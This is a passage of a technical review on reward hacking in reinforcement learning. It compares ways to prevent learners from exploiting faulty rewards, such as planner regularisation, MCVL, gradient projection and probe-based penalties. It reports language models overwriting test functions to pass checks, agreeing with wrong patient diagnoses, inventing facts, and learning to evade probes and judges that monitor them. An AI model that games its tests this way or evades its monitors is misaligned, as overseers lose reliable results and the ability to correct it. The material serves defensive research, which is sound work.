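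Guided policy search later dropped the weights and trained the network to copy the controller. Copying has its own problem with missing data, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* quantifies. If a learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the states its teacher visits, the best possible bound on its mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner visits the states itself and the teacher labels them with the right actions, the bound grows as Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, these terms are 10 and 0.1.

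The better bound requires the learner to choose the actions during data collection, and the controller to provide good actions in any state the learner reaches. Levine and Koltun tried this with DAGGER, an algorithm that collects the states the learner visits and labels them with the controller's actions. It performed poorly because the learner at first reached states far from the planned motion, where the controller's actions were large and far from optimal. Giving less weight to these states solved the swimming task and eventually produced a walker that worked without random noise.

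### A critic that guesses

Many algorithms avoid importance weights by training a critic. For each recorded step, the critic's estimate Q(s, a) moves towards a target

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the learner would take there. Using one estimate to train another in this way is called bootstrapping. The controller chose a, so the data contain its result. But if the controller never takes a′ in s′, the data don't determine Q(s′, a′), and the critic has to extrapolate. The policy then follows the gradient of Q towards whichever actions the critic rates highest, including those it has overrated.

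Errors that average to zero still cause overestimates, because the learner picks the action with the highest estimated value. If ten untried actions are equally good and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking action is overrated by 1.5 on average. If every step adds the same overestimate and γ is 0.99, bootstrapping raises the total to about 150.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much learning depends on who collects the data. They trained pairs of identical networks on Atari games. Both networks received the same training batches in the same order, but only one, the active network, played the game. The passive network generally failed to learn from the same data that the active network learned from. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest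 in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the error grew during training.

In a stricter test, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network a copy of the active network's weights, then stopped training the active network but let it continue to supply data. The passive network's performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. More random exploration by the active network reduced the gap. Bootstrapping wasn't the main cause, since computing the passive network's targets with the active network's values eliminated the overestimation but left most of the performance gap. They conclude that the passive network extrapolates badly from data that rarely include actions other than those the active network prefers.

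A learner that collects its own data usually corrects an overestimate by trying the action and receiving less reward than predicted. This doesn't work for a reward hack, because the logged reward is high. If the critic's estimate for route C is 5 and the robot tries it, the log records 10 and the estimate rises. A controller that keeps the robot off C prevents this rise but leaves the original estimate in place, and the policy can act on it as soon as the controller stops intervening.

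### Planner and policy in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2, a prominent method for controlling simulated robots, has this problem during ordinary training. At each step, a planner tries many short action sequences in a learned model of the environment. It scores each by the predicted reward plus the critic's value for the final state, refines the best ones and carries out the first action. The learner's policy generates some of the sequences, and the critic estimates the value of following that policy, but the planner produces all the data.

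*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic's estimates with the policy's actual returns. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot with four action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, they were 746% too high on a sliding task and 2,159% on a running task.

Lin and colleagues trace the overestimation to the mismatch between planner and policy. In their toy example, a planner that looks one step ahead always finds the path to a reward of 10 when it starts on the left, so it never visits another end state that the critic has overrated. When it starts on the right, the overrated state misleads it. A policy that went straight to the highest-valued state would have found the error at once. They also derive a bound in which critic errors widen the gap between planner and policy, which makes the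 policy's preferred actions even rarer in the data. They acknowledge that the bound is quite loose.

Their remedy adds one term to the policy's objective, which becomes

maximise E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) + β log μ(a | s)], with a drawn from π.

The α term encourages random exploration, and μ is the planner's action distribution, which the program stores with each step. The β term therefore favours actions that the planner might have taken, for which the critic has data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and does not alter the planner.

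On 14 humanoid locomotion tasks, the average return after two million steps was more than double that of TD-MPC2. On seven easier tasks with dogs and humanoids, it was only slightly higher. The critic's overestimates shrank substantially on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues had measured them. They also trained a policy that copied the planner and ignored the critic. On the two tasks they tried, it did nearly as well as the full method, which suggests that most of the benefit came from avoiding unfamiliar actions.

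All of this improves the critic's estimate of the proxy reward, so it doesn't address errors in the reward itself. As in guided policy search, the planner uses the same proxy reward as the learner, so if the planner finds the hack on route C, the β term will pull the policy toward that hack.

### How closely to follow the planner

Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, write the choice between the critic and the planner as a single objective:

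maximise E[Q(s, a)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_p).

Here π_p represents the planner, and Q also includes the KL penalties for the rest of the episode. Setting λ to zero recovers TD-MPC2's policy objective. As λ goes to infinity, the learner only imitates the planner, as in the earlier method BMPC. The planner's stored action distributions are partly out of date because they come from older versions of the planner. Serra-Gomez and colleagues therefore train a separate network to summarise them and use that network as π_p.

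The table gives average returns over five runs, with the suite averages calculated from the middle half of the results.

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | BMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and simpler humanoids | 886 | 940 | 939 | 938 | 936 |
| 61-dimensional humanoid | 255 | 532 | 723 | 744 | 590 |
| Humanoid running | 149 | 899 | 907 | 884 | 828 |
| Humanoid simple balance | 66 | 69 | 363 | 690 | 87 |

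Intermediate weights did best on the harder suite, although the confidence intervals are wide. Serra-Gomez and colleagues attribute the weak results at low λ to the mismatch, and the weak results of pure imitation to settling too early on one way of moving. BMPC also differs from their method in other details, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) changes the planner instead. The new planner starts from five rollouts of the policy in the learned model and improves each with one gradient step. This takes 15 evaluations of the model per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner. It also penalizes actions when several critics disagree about their value, since disagreement suggests that the data don't cover those actions. With policies trained by BMPC, the new planner raised the average over the middle half of results by 26.7% across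 24 tasks.

With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, the new planner mostly performed worse than the original. On one suite, TD-MPC2 scored 657 with its own planner, 433 with the new one and 367 with no planner. The drop from 657 to 367 shows how much a policy can depend on the controller that produced its data. The evidence for the disagreement penalty is mixed. Removing it made little difference on two of four tasks, slightly reduced performance on a third and improved performance on the fourth. Adding it to TD-MPC2's original planner lowered performance in all three groups of tasks.

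*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) makes three changes to TD-M(PC)² to produce PL-MPC. The critic's targets include rewards from three steps instead of one, so they rely less on bootstrapping. The planner assigns less value to final states on which the critics disagree. The policy also imitates the planner's actions more strongly when they come from high-scoring episodes. PL-MPC had a higher average return than TD-M(PC)² on eight of 13 humanoid tasks and a lower one on the other five. The average return rose from 98 to 387 on the hardest balancing task, with a standard deviation of 255 between runs, and fell from 852 to 658 on running. With PL-MPC, a robot arm trained only in simulation fitted a wrench over a nut in 74% of 31 attempts, compared with 61% for TD-M(PC)², a difference that could easily be chance.

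### When the controller knows more

More data and better critics would reduce these errors, but a controller and a learner can also disagree when every estimate is exact. Suppose the learner adds β times the average log-probability it gives the controller's actions to its expected reward. For a one-step choice with a separate score for each action k, the combined gradient is

π_k (R_k − R̄) + β (q_k − π_k),

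where R̄ is the learner's average reward and q_k is the controller's probability of taking action k. The first part is the policy gradient and the second pulls the learner towards the controller. If the controller never takes an action, q_k is zero and the sum is π_k(R_k − R̄ − β). The action's score then rises only if its reward beats the average by more than β.

Unequal information can make the second part misleading. Suppose a gate closes route B on half of all days, so that B yields two deliveries when open and none when closed. The controller receives a signal from the gate, so it takes B on open days and A on closed days and averages 1.5 deliveries. The learner has no signal, so the best it can do by imitation is to take A and B equally often, which averages 1.0. It would do better to drive up and look first, which loses 0.2 deliveries but still averages 1.3. The controller never looks,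 because it already has the signal. When the learner is splitting its trips between A and B, its probability of looking therefore rises only if β is below 0.3, no matter how many of the controller's trips it trains on.

Keeping the controller may not be an option because, as Levine and Koltun point out, a policy trained in simulation may have to run on a robot with limited sensors, where only the learned policy is usable. Guided policy search can help because it pushes controllers towards behaviour that the learner can reproduce. It usually succeeded on the blind peg task, where only the controllers had the hole's position. But such a controller isn't guaranteed to start looking at the gate, because the method discourages anything the learner almost never does.

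Lowering β is risky if the reward may be wrong. In the gate example, route C still logs ten deliveries, so its score rises for any β below 9. A weight low enough to let the learner look at the gate also lets it take the hack. The controller's record contains neither behaviour, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A better solution is to limit the controller to the learner's sensors before copying it. A planner that minimises driving time would then also have to look at the gate, but would still have no reason to pass the faulty sensor.

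### When the controller has another objective

Giving both the same information doesn't help if they optimise different things. With Serra-Gomez and colleagues' objective, the learner's gradient is

∇E[Q(s, a)] − λ ∇KL(π ‖ q),

and for a one-step choice it settles, as with the KL penalty in RLHF, on probabilities proportional to q_k exp(R_k/λ). Suppose a planner that minimises driving time takes B on 99% of trips, A on 0.9% and C on 0.1%. The learner takes C more often than B once λ falls below 1.16. At λ = 2 it takes C on about 5% of trips.

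Yang and colleagues' SaGui also combines reward and imitation, but its imitation weight depends on the safety cost, so a high task reward alone can't turn the guide off.

When the reward may be wrong, an independent controller is the better default for behaviour that could do lasting harm. For other behaviour, the controller can easily be wrong instead. A planner that minimises driving time might choose A because it is shorter, even though B makes twice as many real deliveries. Designers can use the disagreement between the planner and the learner to decide which trips to inspect. At λ = 2, the learner takes C 52 times as often as the planner does, and A and B slightly less often. Checking trips at random would find C about once in 20, whereas sorting them by π/q would put C first.

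### When the learner outperforms its controller

A controller with the right objective and the same information as the learner can still perform worse than the learner. Suppose the controller always takes A, and the learner has found that B is better. With the combined gradient above, the learner settles on B with probability 1 − β, so at β = 0.5 it takes B on only half its trips. More data from the controller would only add more examples of A. Serra-Gomez and colleagues raise this concern about planners, warning that copying one may keep the learner's performance close to the planner's.

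The same weight hardly restrains a hack. If the learner chooses between A and C, whose sensor is faulty, instead of between A and B, it ends up choosing C with probability 1 − β/9, or 94% at β = 0.5. A fixed imitation weight therefore holds back a modest real improvement more than a large false one.

PL-MPC varies the weight from one episode to the next. Its policy gradient is the gradient of TD-M(PC)²'s objective plus

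½ w(τ) ∇log π(a | s), with w(τ) = exp[(G(τ) − median)/(standard deviation)], capped at 10.

G(τ) is the episode's total reward, and the median and standard deviation come from recently sampled episodes. The learner therefore imitates the planner's best episodes and largely ignores its worst. The weight uses rewards the robot actually received, so a critic's overestimate can't inflate it directly. Boyalakuntla and colleagues found that starting this imitation after 750,000 steps instead of 200,000 raised the return on a hard sitting task from 635 to 805 but lowered it on a hurdles task from 466 to 414.

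When the reward is wrong, these weights favour the hack. If the planner takes C by accident on one trip in 100 and B on the rest, each B trip gets a weight of 1 and the C trip gets the maximum weight of 10. A learner that fits the weighted trips then takes C on 9% of its own trips, nine times as often as the planner.

Logged reward therefore can't show whether the learner has improved on its controller or found a hack. The robot loses one real delivery per trip if it stays on A when B is available, and the same if it leaves A for C. Because these losses are equal, following the reward without a check on real deliveries is worthwhile only if the improvement is more likely to be real than false. It must be much more likely to be real if the hack could also damage something.

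Boyalakuntla and colleagues' benchmark has a mild version of this problem. The humanoid earns reward for every step it stays upright, and they note that policies can accumulate substantial returns from this without completing the task. On the maze task, PL-MPC narrowly earned the highest average return of the six methods they compared, but its success rate was zero.

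## Screening experience and restricting updates

Designers can also let the learner try any action and limit what it learns from the results. This requires no controller or list of forbidden actions, but designers still need a way to select which experiences the learner should learn from, and the proxy reward is not enough on its own.

### Forecasting what a new experience would teach

Opryshko and colleagues, whose test of penalty weights often found none that worked, use the learner's existing estimates of value to decide. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), works with learners that store experience in a buffer and train on samples from it. Each stored item is a transition, which consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The learner first trains on a seed dataset that contains no hacks. This gives it a critic Q and a reward model R̂, which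 predicts the proxy reward for any state and action. MCVL then handles each new transition as follows:

1. Compare the observed reward with the prediction. If they nearly agree, store the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the learner and train both for the same number of steps, one on the buffer alone and one on the buffer plus the new transition.
3. Run both copies' policies from the same starting states for n steps, in the environment or a model of it, and score each by the average of Σₜ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ), where the sum covers the n steps. R̂ and Q stay frozen at the live learner's current values.
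4. Store the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, discard it and restart the episode.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward model has seen only routes A and B. It correctly predicts rewards of 1 and 2 for these, and it predicts 1 for route C. When the robot tries C and logs a reward of 10, the gap between the predicted and logged rewards triggers a check, which compares two copies of the robot. The copy that trains on this trip learns to take C every time, which the reward model scores at 1. The copy that doesn't train on it takes B, which scores 2, so MCVL discards the trip. If the reward model had predicted 3 for C, MCVL would have kept the trip, and the robot would have learned the hack.

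MCVL's check would also discard genuine discoveries, such as a trip on a new route D that delivers three parcels when the reward model predicts one. The learner can find better ways to reach outcomes it already estimates to be valuable, but it has difficulty learning that something new is valuable.

### The 2ε guarantee

Let ε be the largest amount by which a score can differ from a policy's expected true reward. The two scores can be wrong in opposite directions, so their difference can be wrong by up to 2ε. MCVL therefore rejects any transition that would lower the forecast policy's expected true reward by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε.

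When the scoring runs use the true dynamics and there are enough of them to average out chance, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ ε_Q,

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic, measured against the true reward. With the main gridworld settings of γ = 0.95 and n = 30, a reward error of 0.05 and a critic error of 1 make ε about 1.0, so one admitted transition could cost up to 2.0. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real gap to be smaller because both copies face the same evaluator, so many errors cancel.

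The guarantee covers one transition at a time and doesn't limit the total loss over thousands of them. Also, ε_R includes the reward model's error on the hack itself, so ε is small only if the model already predicts roughly the right reward for behaviour that isn't in the seed data.

### Results and missed hacks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on the four gridworlds from their penalty test and on three simulated robots, with ten runs each. A robot arm earned a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. A four-legged robot earned a bonus for hard impacts at speed, as if its sensors had malfunctioned, and a two-legged runner earned one for dropping its front end close to the ground. Ordinary learners hacked these rewards. In all seven tasks, learners using MCVL reached a final true performance comparable to that of a learner trained on the true reward. Training took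 1.8 times as long for the arm, 3.0 times for the four-legged robot and 4.2 times for the runner.

Much of this protection came from the reward model. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the model after fitting it to the seed data, trained the learner on its predictions and admitted every transition, the learner still matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But without the check, true performance collapsed in the "absent supervisor" gridworld, where a shortcut goes unpunished when no supervisor is present. In the tomato gridworld, MCVL worked only when the scoring runs used a model given the tomatoes' true watering status. That is a large advantage, since the hack consists of making tomatoes look watered.

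Comparing the policy before and after a single training step takes less compute, but it didn't reliably prevent hacking. One step barely changes the policy, and by the time behaviour does change, the critic and the reward model have learned to score the hack highly. Training the copies for longer shows what behaviour a transition leads to while the evaluator still has its old values. When the forecasts were too short, the learner took longer to learn the hack but still learned it.

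MCVL also misses any hack that its evaluator scores highly from the start. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat that collects bonus items instead of finishing the race. If the seed data teach the reward model that bonus items are good, a policy that circles them scores well. MCVL would miss the damaged parcels on route B for the same reason, because the reward model has learned that B is worth 2 and has seen no evidence to the contrary.

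### Keeping updates in clean directions

Training two copies of a large language model for every surprising answer would take a lot of compute. Researchers have tried restricting the update instead. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the main direction of weight change at training steps 20 and 80. The cosine similarity between the two directions was around 0.8 in a run without reward hacking. In a run that hacked, it was about 0.2 lower on average and below 0.1 in some layers.

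Their method first trains the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and records how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition splits this change into directions in the layer's output, ordered by size. The method keeps the top K as the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its share of the clean change. The update can then alter the layer's output only along directions that clean training used.

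The test used a three-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. With ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps as the model learned to use the loophole. With one trusted direction, the proxy reward didn't reach that level within 400 steps. With five or ten, the model didn't start using the loophole until about step 200. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

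| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Deng, Huang and colleagues describe this as delaying the hack, which is accurate for the higher ranks. Their batch sizes imply about 95 steps per epoch, so the table ends just before those runs reach step 200. The geometry also suggests a delay. If a hack's gradient lies at 80 degrees to a single trusted direction, the projected update still makes about 3% of the original progress towards the hack. The method also leaves the input side of each matrix unconstrained, so training can change which prompts trigger a trusted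 output. Deng, Huang and colleagues tested one model on one task and call their study preliminary.

### Avoiding steep gains

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrict the update without any clean examples. They argue that hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. If the true reward varies smoothly, two nearly identical answers can't differ much in quality, so a proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. Their method favours flat regions by training the model to

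maximise J_proxy(θ) − κ‖∇J_proxy(θ)‖²,

where κ sets the strength. Writing L for −J_proxy, the program estimates the extra term's effect from two gradients a small step δ apart:

[∇L(θ + δ∇L(θ)) − ∇L(θ)] / δ.

This adds little time, because generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step in one experiment, while the update went from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

In the delivery robot example, moving between two routes produces a steep gradient halfway, and the steepness grows with the difference in reward. With exact gradients, any κ between about 0.33 and 2.6 lets the robot move from A to B, a gain of 1, but creates a ridge that blocks the move from B to C, a gain of 8. At κ = 1, the robot settles on B with route C at about 3.5%, for a true reward of 1.93. The penalty would also block a real improvement of 8. If noisy updates carried C past about 44%, the robot would continue to "always C", where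 the gradient is zero.

Ackermann and colleagues also examine a less direct method called reference resets. Training uses the usual KL penalty, but every few hundred or thousand steps the current policy becomes the new reference. In theory, i periods with weight β have the same optimum as a single penalty with weight β/i measured from the original policy. For the delivery robot, ten periods at β = 10 would therefore end at the β = 1 policy, which takes C on 87% of trips. In their experiments, however, resets did better than any fixed weight they tried. They attribute this to training long enough in each period for the gradient to shrink, and they found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers as the gradient shrank. On a summarisation task, resets raised one small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as measured with a larger reward model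 in place of human judges. Resets made no difference for the best of the four models tested.

The clearest test of reward hacking used a small language model to judge answers to school mathematics problems. Without regularisation, the trained model learned to exploit the judge by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags.

| Training | Accuracy, 0.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters |
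|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse for the length of these runs, but in Deng, Huang and colleagues' loophole test it only delayed the collapse, and true reward was zero by the second epoch. Different tuning could explain this. Another possible reason is that a loophole isn't a sharp peak if it works however the model words its answer. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour flat but wrong maxima, and could then even cause hacking.

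### Marking down answers that look like shortcuts

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) use the model's own activations to decide how much it should learn from each rollout. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. One sentence in each pair describes gaming a measure and the other describes doing the work. They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction d.

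The model trains on groups of 16 answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets a score h · d, where h is its activation, and z is that score standardised within its group. Wu and Tang change the reward of above-average answers in one of two ways:

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r [1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))]

Answers with z at or below zero keep their reward. The advantage, which replaces R − b in the policy gradient, is then (r′ − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

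In the coding task, the model could overwrite the function that tested its program. It earned a reward of 0.5 if the program compiled and another 3 if the tests passed. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a hack after 200 training steps, with α = 2.

| Model | No intervention | Additive | Multiplicative | Penalty from a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 64.8 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
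| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 47.8 | 15.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 47.9 | 18.1 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 44.0 | 16.0 | – |

Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the problems after training with the multiplicative version, compared with 1.2% without it and 15.2% when it trained without the loophole.

At α = 2, the multiplicative version, which Wu and Tang call a discount, is a penalty. It lowers the reward for a hack with z = 1 from 3.5 to −1.6. The additive version lowers it only to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that fails. The multiplicative version at α = 1 leaves 0.94, also more than an honest failure earns, and Phi-4-mini hacked 84.0% of the time at that setting. To deter hacking, the reward for it seems to need to fall below the reward for an honest failure.

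Even then, the method reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and 200 steps are too few to tell whether the remaining hacking would grow. Because z compares answers within a group, some answers in a group made up entirely of hacks still fall below the average and keep their full reward. This could favour hacks with a weaker shortcut signal.

Reward hacking also depends on how often the model can succeed honestly. In Wu and Tang's unprotected runs, models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then attempted honest solutions, but returned to hacking when those rarely worked. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also found that including easier problems can reduce hacking.

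### Discarding a hack or penalising it

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, compared penalising hacks with discarding them. A model with four billion parameters could overwrite the test function in coding problems, and without intervention it hacked 79% of the time after training. With a perfect detector, penalising the hacks reduced this to about 0%, and discarding them reduced it to 0.9%. Some hacking remained after discarding because answers that solved the problem correctly and also overwrote the tests weren't counted as hacks, so training still reinforced the overwriting. In the same way, rewarding trips on route B can raise the probability of C through shared parameters. Unlike a penalty on C, discarding trips on C doesn't counteract this increase.

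Penalties did more damage than discarding when the detector was wrong. *Steering RL Training* set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. If that reward is 1 and the detector is 90% accurate with random errors, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average, a hack 0.1 and an honest failure −0.1. At 70% accuracy, the figures are 0.7, 0.3 and −0.3. A model that rarely solves the problem therefore still earns more by hacking, while correct answers often lose their reward. A penalty above 1.25 at 90% accuracy, or 2.5 at 70%, would make hacking worse than failing but would also make training noisier. Discarding does less harm to correct answers because a false alarm only wastes the sample, but each hack that the detector misses keeps its full reward. In the experiments with these weaker detectors, penalties reduced hacking more than discarding did but also lowered coding performance more.

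How well a detector prevents hacking depends on the pattern of its mistakes as well as its accuracy, because real mistakes aren't random. Penalties based on a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, brought hacking to 0% even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. The 90% accurate detector with random mistakes left hacking at an average of 15%, with one of three runs learning the hack. The probe may have picked up early signs of hacking. But Wong and colleagues found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate probes and judges by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Monitors that leaked more learning signal suppressed hacking better but were also evaded more often. This is an argument against penalties, because penalising an answer gives the model more information about the detector than discarding it does.

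Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, found a similar advantage for penalties when repairing a model after training. They split a reconstructed reward into features and identified those responsible for hacking. Ignoring these features cut the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 0.62, while penalising them cut it to 0.41.

MCVL is the exception, because it worked less well when Opryshko and colleagues stored rejected transitions with a large negative reward than when they discarded them. MCVL detects a hack by letting a copy of the learner learn it, and the stored penalties stopped the copies from learning the hacks. Penalties therefore seem better when an accurate detector works independently of the learner, while discarding seems better when detection depends on what the learner can still learn or when false alarms are common.

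### What designers need beforehand

MCVL needs seed data without hacks. In one gridworld, 300 training steps on such data were enough to prevent hacking in every run, but without any, MCVL hacked the reward as the ordinary learner did. Opryshko and colleagues produced the gridworld data by removing the hack from the environment, which designers can do only if they already know about it. The robots' seed data came from random actions, which were unlikely to trigger the bonuses. Random actions work when the hack is hard to find and random behaviour reveals enough about the task.

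Gradient projection needs clean supervised examples, and those could contain a loophole that nobody has noticed. Gradient regularisation needs neither clean data nor a detector, but someone has to choose κ, which Ackermann and colleagues did by searching over values. Wu and Tang's method needs access to the model's activations and a correct guess about what kind of thought accompanies hacking. Wu and Tang also tried directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, but both tracked the hack less well. Beigi and colleagues' method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hack.

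Cleaning the data before reinforcement learning starts can take less work than checking every rollout. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed hacked examples from the fine-tuning data, which requires checking a fixed set of answers once. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalizing hacks during training also let the true reward recover, but it requires running a detector on every rollout. The penalties also reduced hacking on other coding tasks, from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

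Designers may not need to describe every hack in advance. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model periodically read training rollouts and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every rollout. In clinical counselling and creative writing, the method allowed longer training before quality declined, and it improved results on external benchmarks. The language model can write a penalty for a hack only after the hack appears in the rollouts it reads and it recognises the hack as a fault.

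## Shaping what language models sample during training

Penalties and filters act on a hack after it has appeared in a rollout. With a language model, designers can also change which rollouts are likely to appear, and the easiest way is to change the prompt. Prompts have a large influence because a pretrained model can do many things before reinforcement learning starts, often including the hack.

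### A learner that starts with the hack

Suppose a hack takes 20 tokens to write and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A policy that chose tokens uniformly at random would write the hack with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so no training run would sample it. A pretrained model can write one immediately because it was trained on a lot of code, including test functions that check nothing. It explores by sampling from this pretrained distribution, whereas a robot explores by taking random actions.

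Before training, the four-billion-parameter model in *Steering RL Training* overwrote the test function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. The prompt included the function's name but didn't mention that the model could replace the function. At that rate, the chance of at least one such answer is 21% in a training step of 256 answers and 90% over ten steps. In every unprotected run, the model was hacking within about 80 to 100 steps.

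Two other hacks developed from the model's ordinary habits, and neither needed a prompt or fine-tuning to get started. Wong and colleagues trained the same model to answer medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis, and half of the suggestions were wrong. The model earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for an incorrect answer that agreed with the patient, and it learned to go along with the patient. In another environment, the model wrote short biographies and earned reward for both the number of facts and their accuracy. It learned to add false facts.

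### Predicting when hacking takes over

Because the starting rate alone doesn't determine when hacking takes over, Deng and colleagues built the SimHack simulator to predict it. The simulator gives each training problem its own probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and adjusts them after each simulated batch of answers. Leaving out a smoothing term, the adjustment is

Δ ← Δ + η(AΔ + b),

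where Δ is how far training has shifted the log-odds of a behaviour on one problem, and η is the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the existing shift, and b adds the effect of the latest answers, whichever problems they came from.

Suppose a model hacks one problem 1% of the time and otherwise fails. If η is 1, b stays at 0.1, and A is zero, the hack rate reaches 50% after 46 steps. If A is 0.05, the shift reinforces itself and the hack rate reaches 50% after 25 steps. The model doesn't have to sample a hack on that problem in either case.

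Deng and colleagues tested the simulator on eight training recipes for the larger of their two models. The simulator's predictions of the order in which hacking took over had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual order, compared with 0.67 for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. On one recipe, both methods had an error of exactly zero, which would happen if no run reached the threshold before training ended. Leaving that recipe out raises both methods' average errors slightly, so the simulator's advantage doesn't depend on it.

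They then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. With four hand-designed orders selected using the simulator's predictions, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The ten small-model runs used for the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while one run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves compute once it replaces three large runs.

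Putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when honest successes are too rare to compete with a hack. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduce hacking, which is compatible with this if the easy problems are spread through the run.

The most common shortcut at the start of training doesn't always become the dominant one. In Deng and colleagues' second environment, the prompt showed the example tests and asked for minimal code. Among answers that passed only those examples, flawed attempts at a general solution were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A designer who inspected a sample of early answers would probably have worried about the flawed general solutions rather than the hard-coding.

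Putting the training problems in a better order lets designers train the model for longer before the hack takes over, but it doesn't remove the loophole. The simulator also needs data from earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that can label the hacks in those runs.

### Settling before finding the intended behaviour

A pretrained model can also explore too little. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned classic safety gridworlds into text and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models instead learned to step back and forth over a single tile. At the two largest sizes, the proxy reward settled at about 22 and the true reward near 0, whereas completing laps would have earned roughly 45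 to 50 on both.

The proxy reward therefore already favoured the intended behaviour, but the models never sampled it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. The models could read the grid well enough to head for the nearest reward, and training reinforced that before they had tried anything else. The training method may have contributed, because it compared rollouts in groups of only four. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts appears in about 4% of groups of four and 15% of groups of 16.

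In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, the models learned the shortcut that goes unpunished when no supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a proxy reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25, in runs that Çağatan and Zhao had to stop before convergence. Wider exploration would probably not have fixed the problem, because the shortcut earns more proxy reward than the safe route when the supervisor is away, although they again describe it as a failure to discover the safe route.

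Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference, and neither did showing the model its last ten steps instead of two. A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored regions only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the hacks, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. Randomness in individual tokens doesn't make the model keep trying a different route.

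Prompts had a larger effect when they specified the goal. A 235-billion-parameter model with no training on Boat Race had an average true reward of −9.06 when the prompt didn't mention laps and 21.96 when it did. A version of the model that reasons before acting earned 48.42 with the prompt that didn't mention laps, so mentioning them closed only part of the gap between the two versions.

### Sampling under one prompt and updating under another

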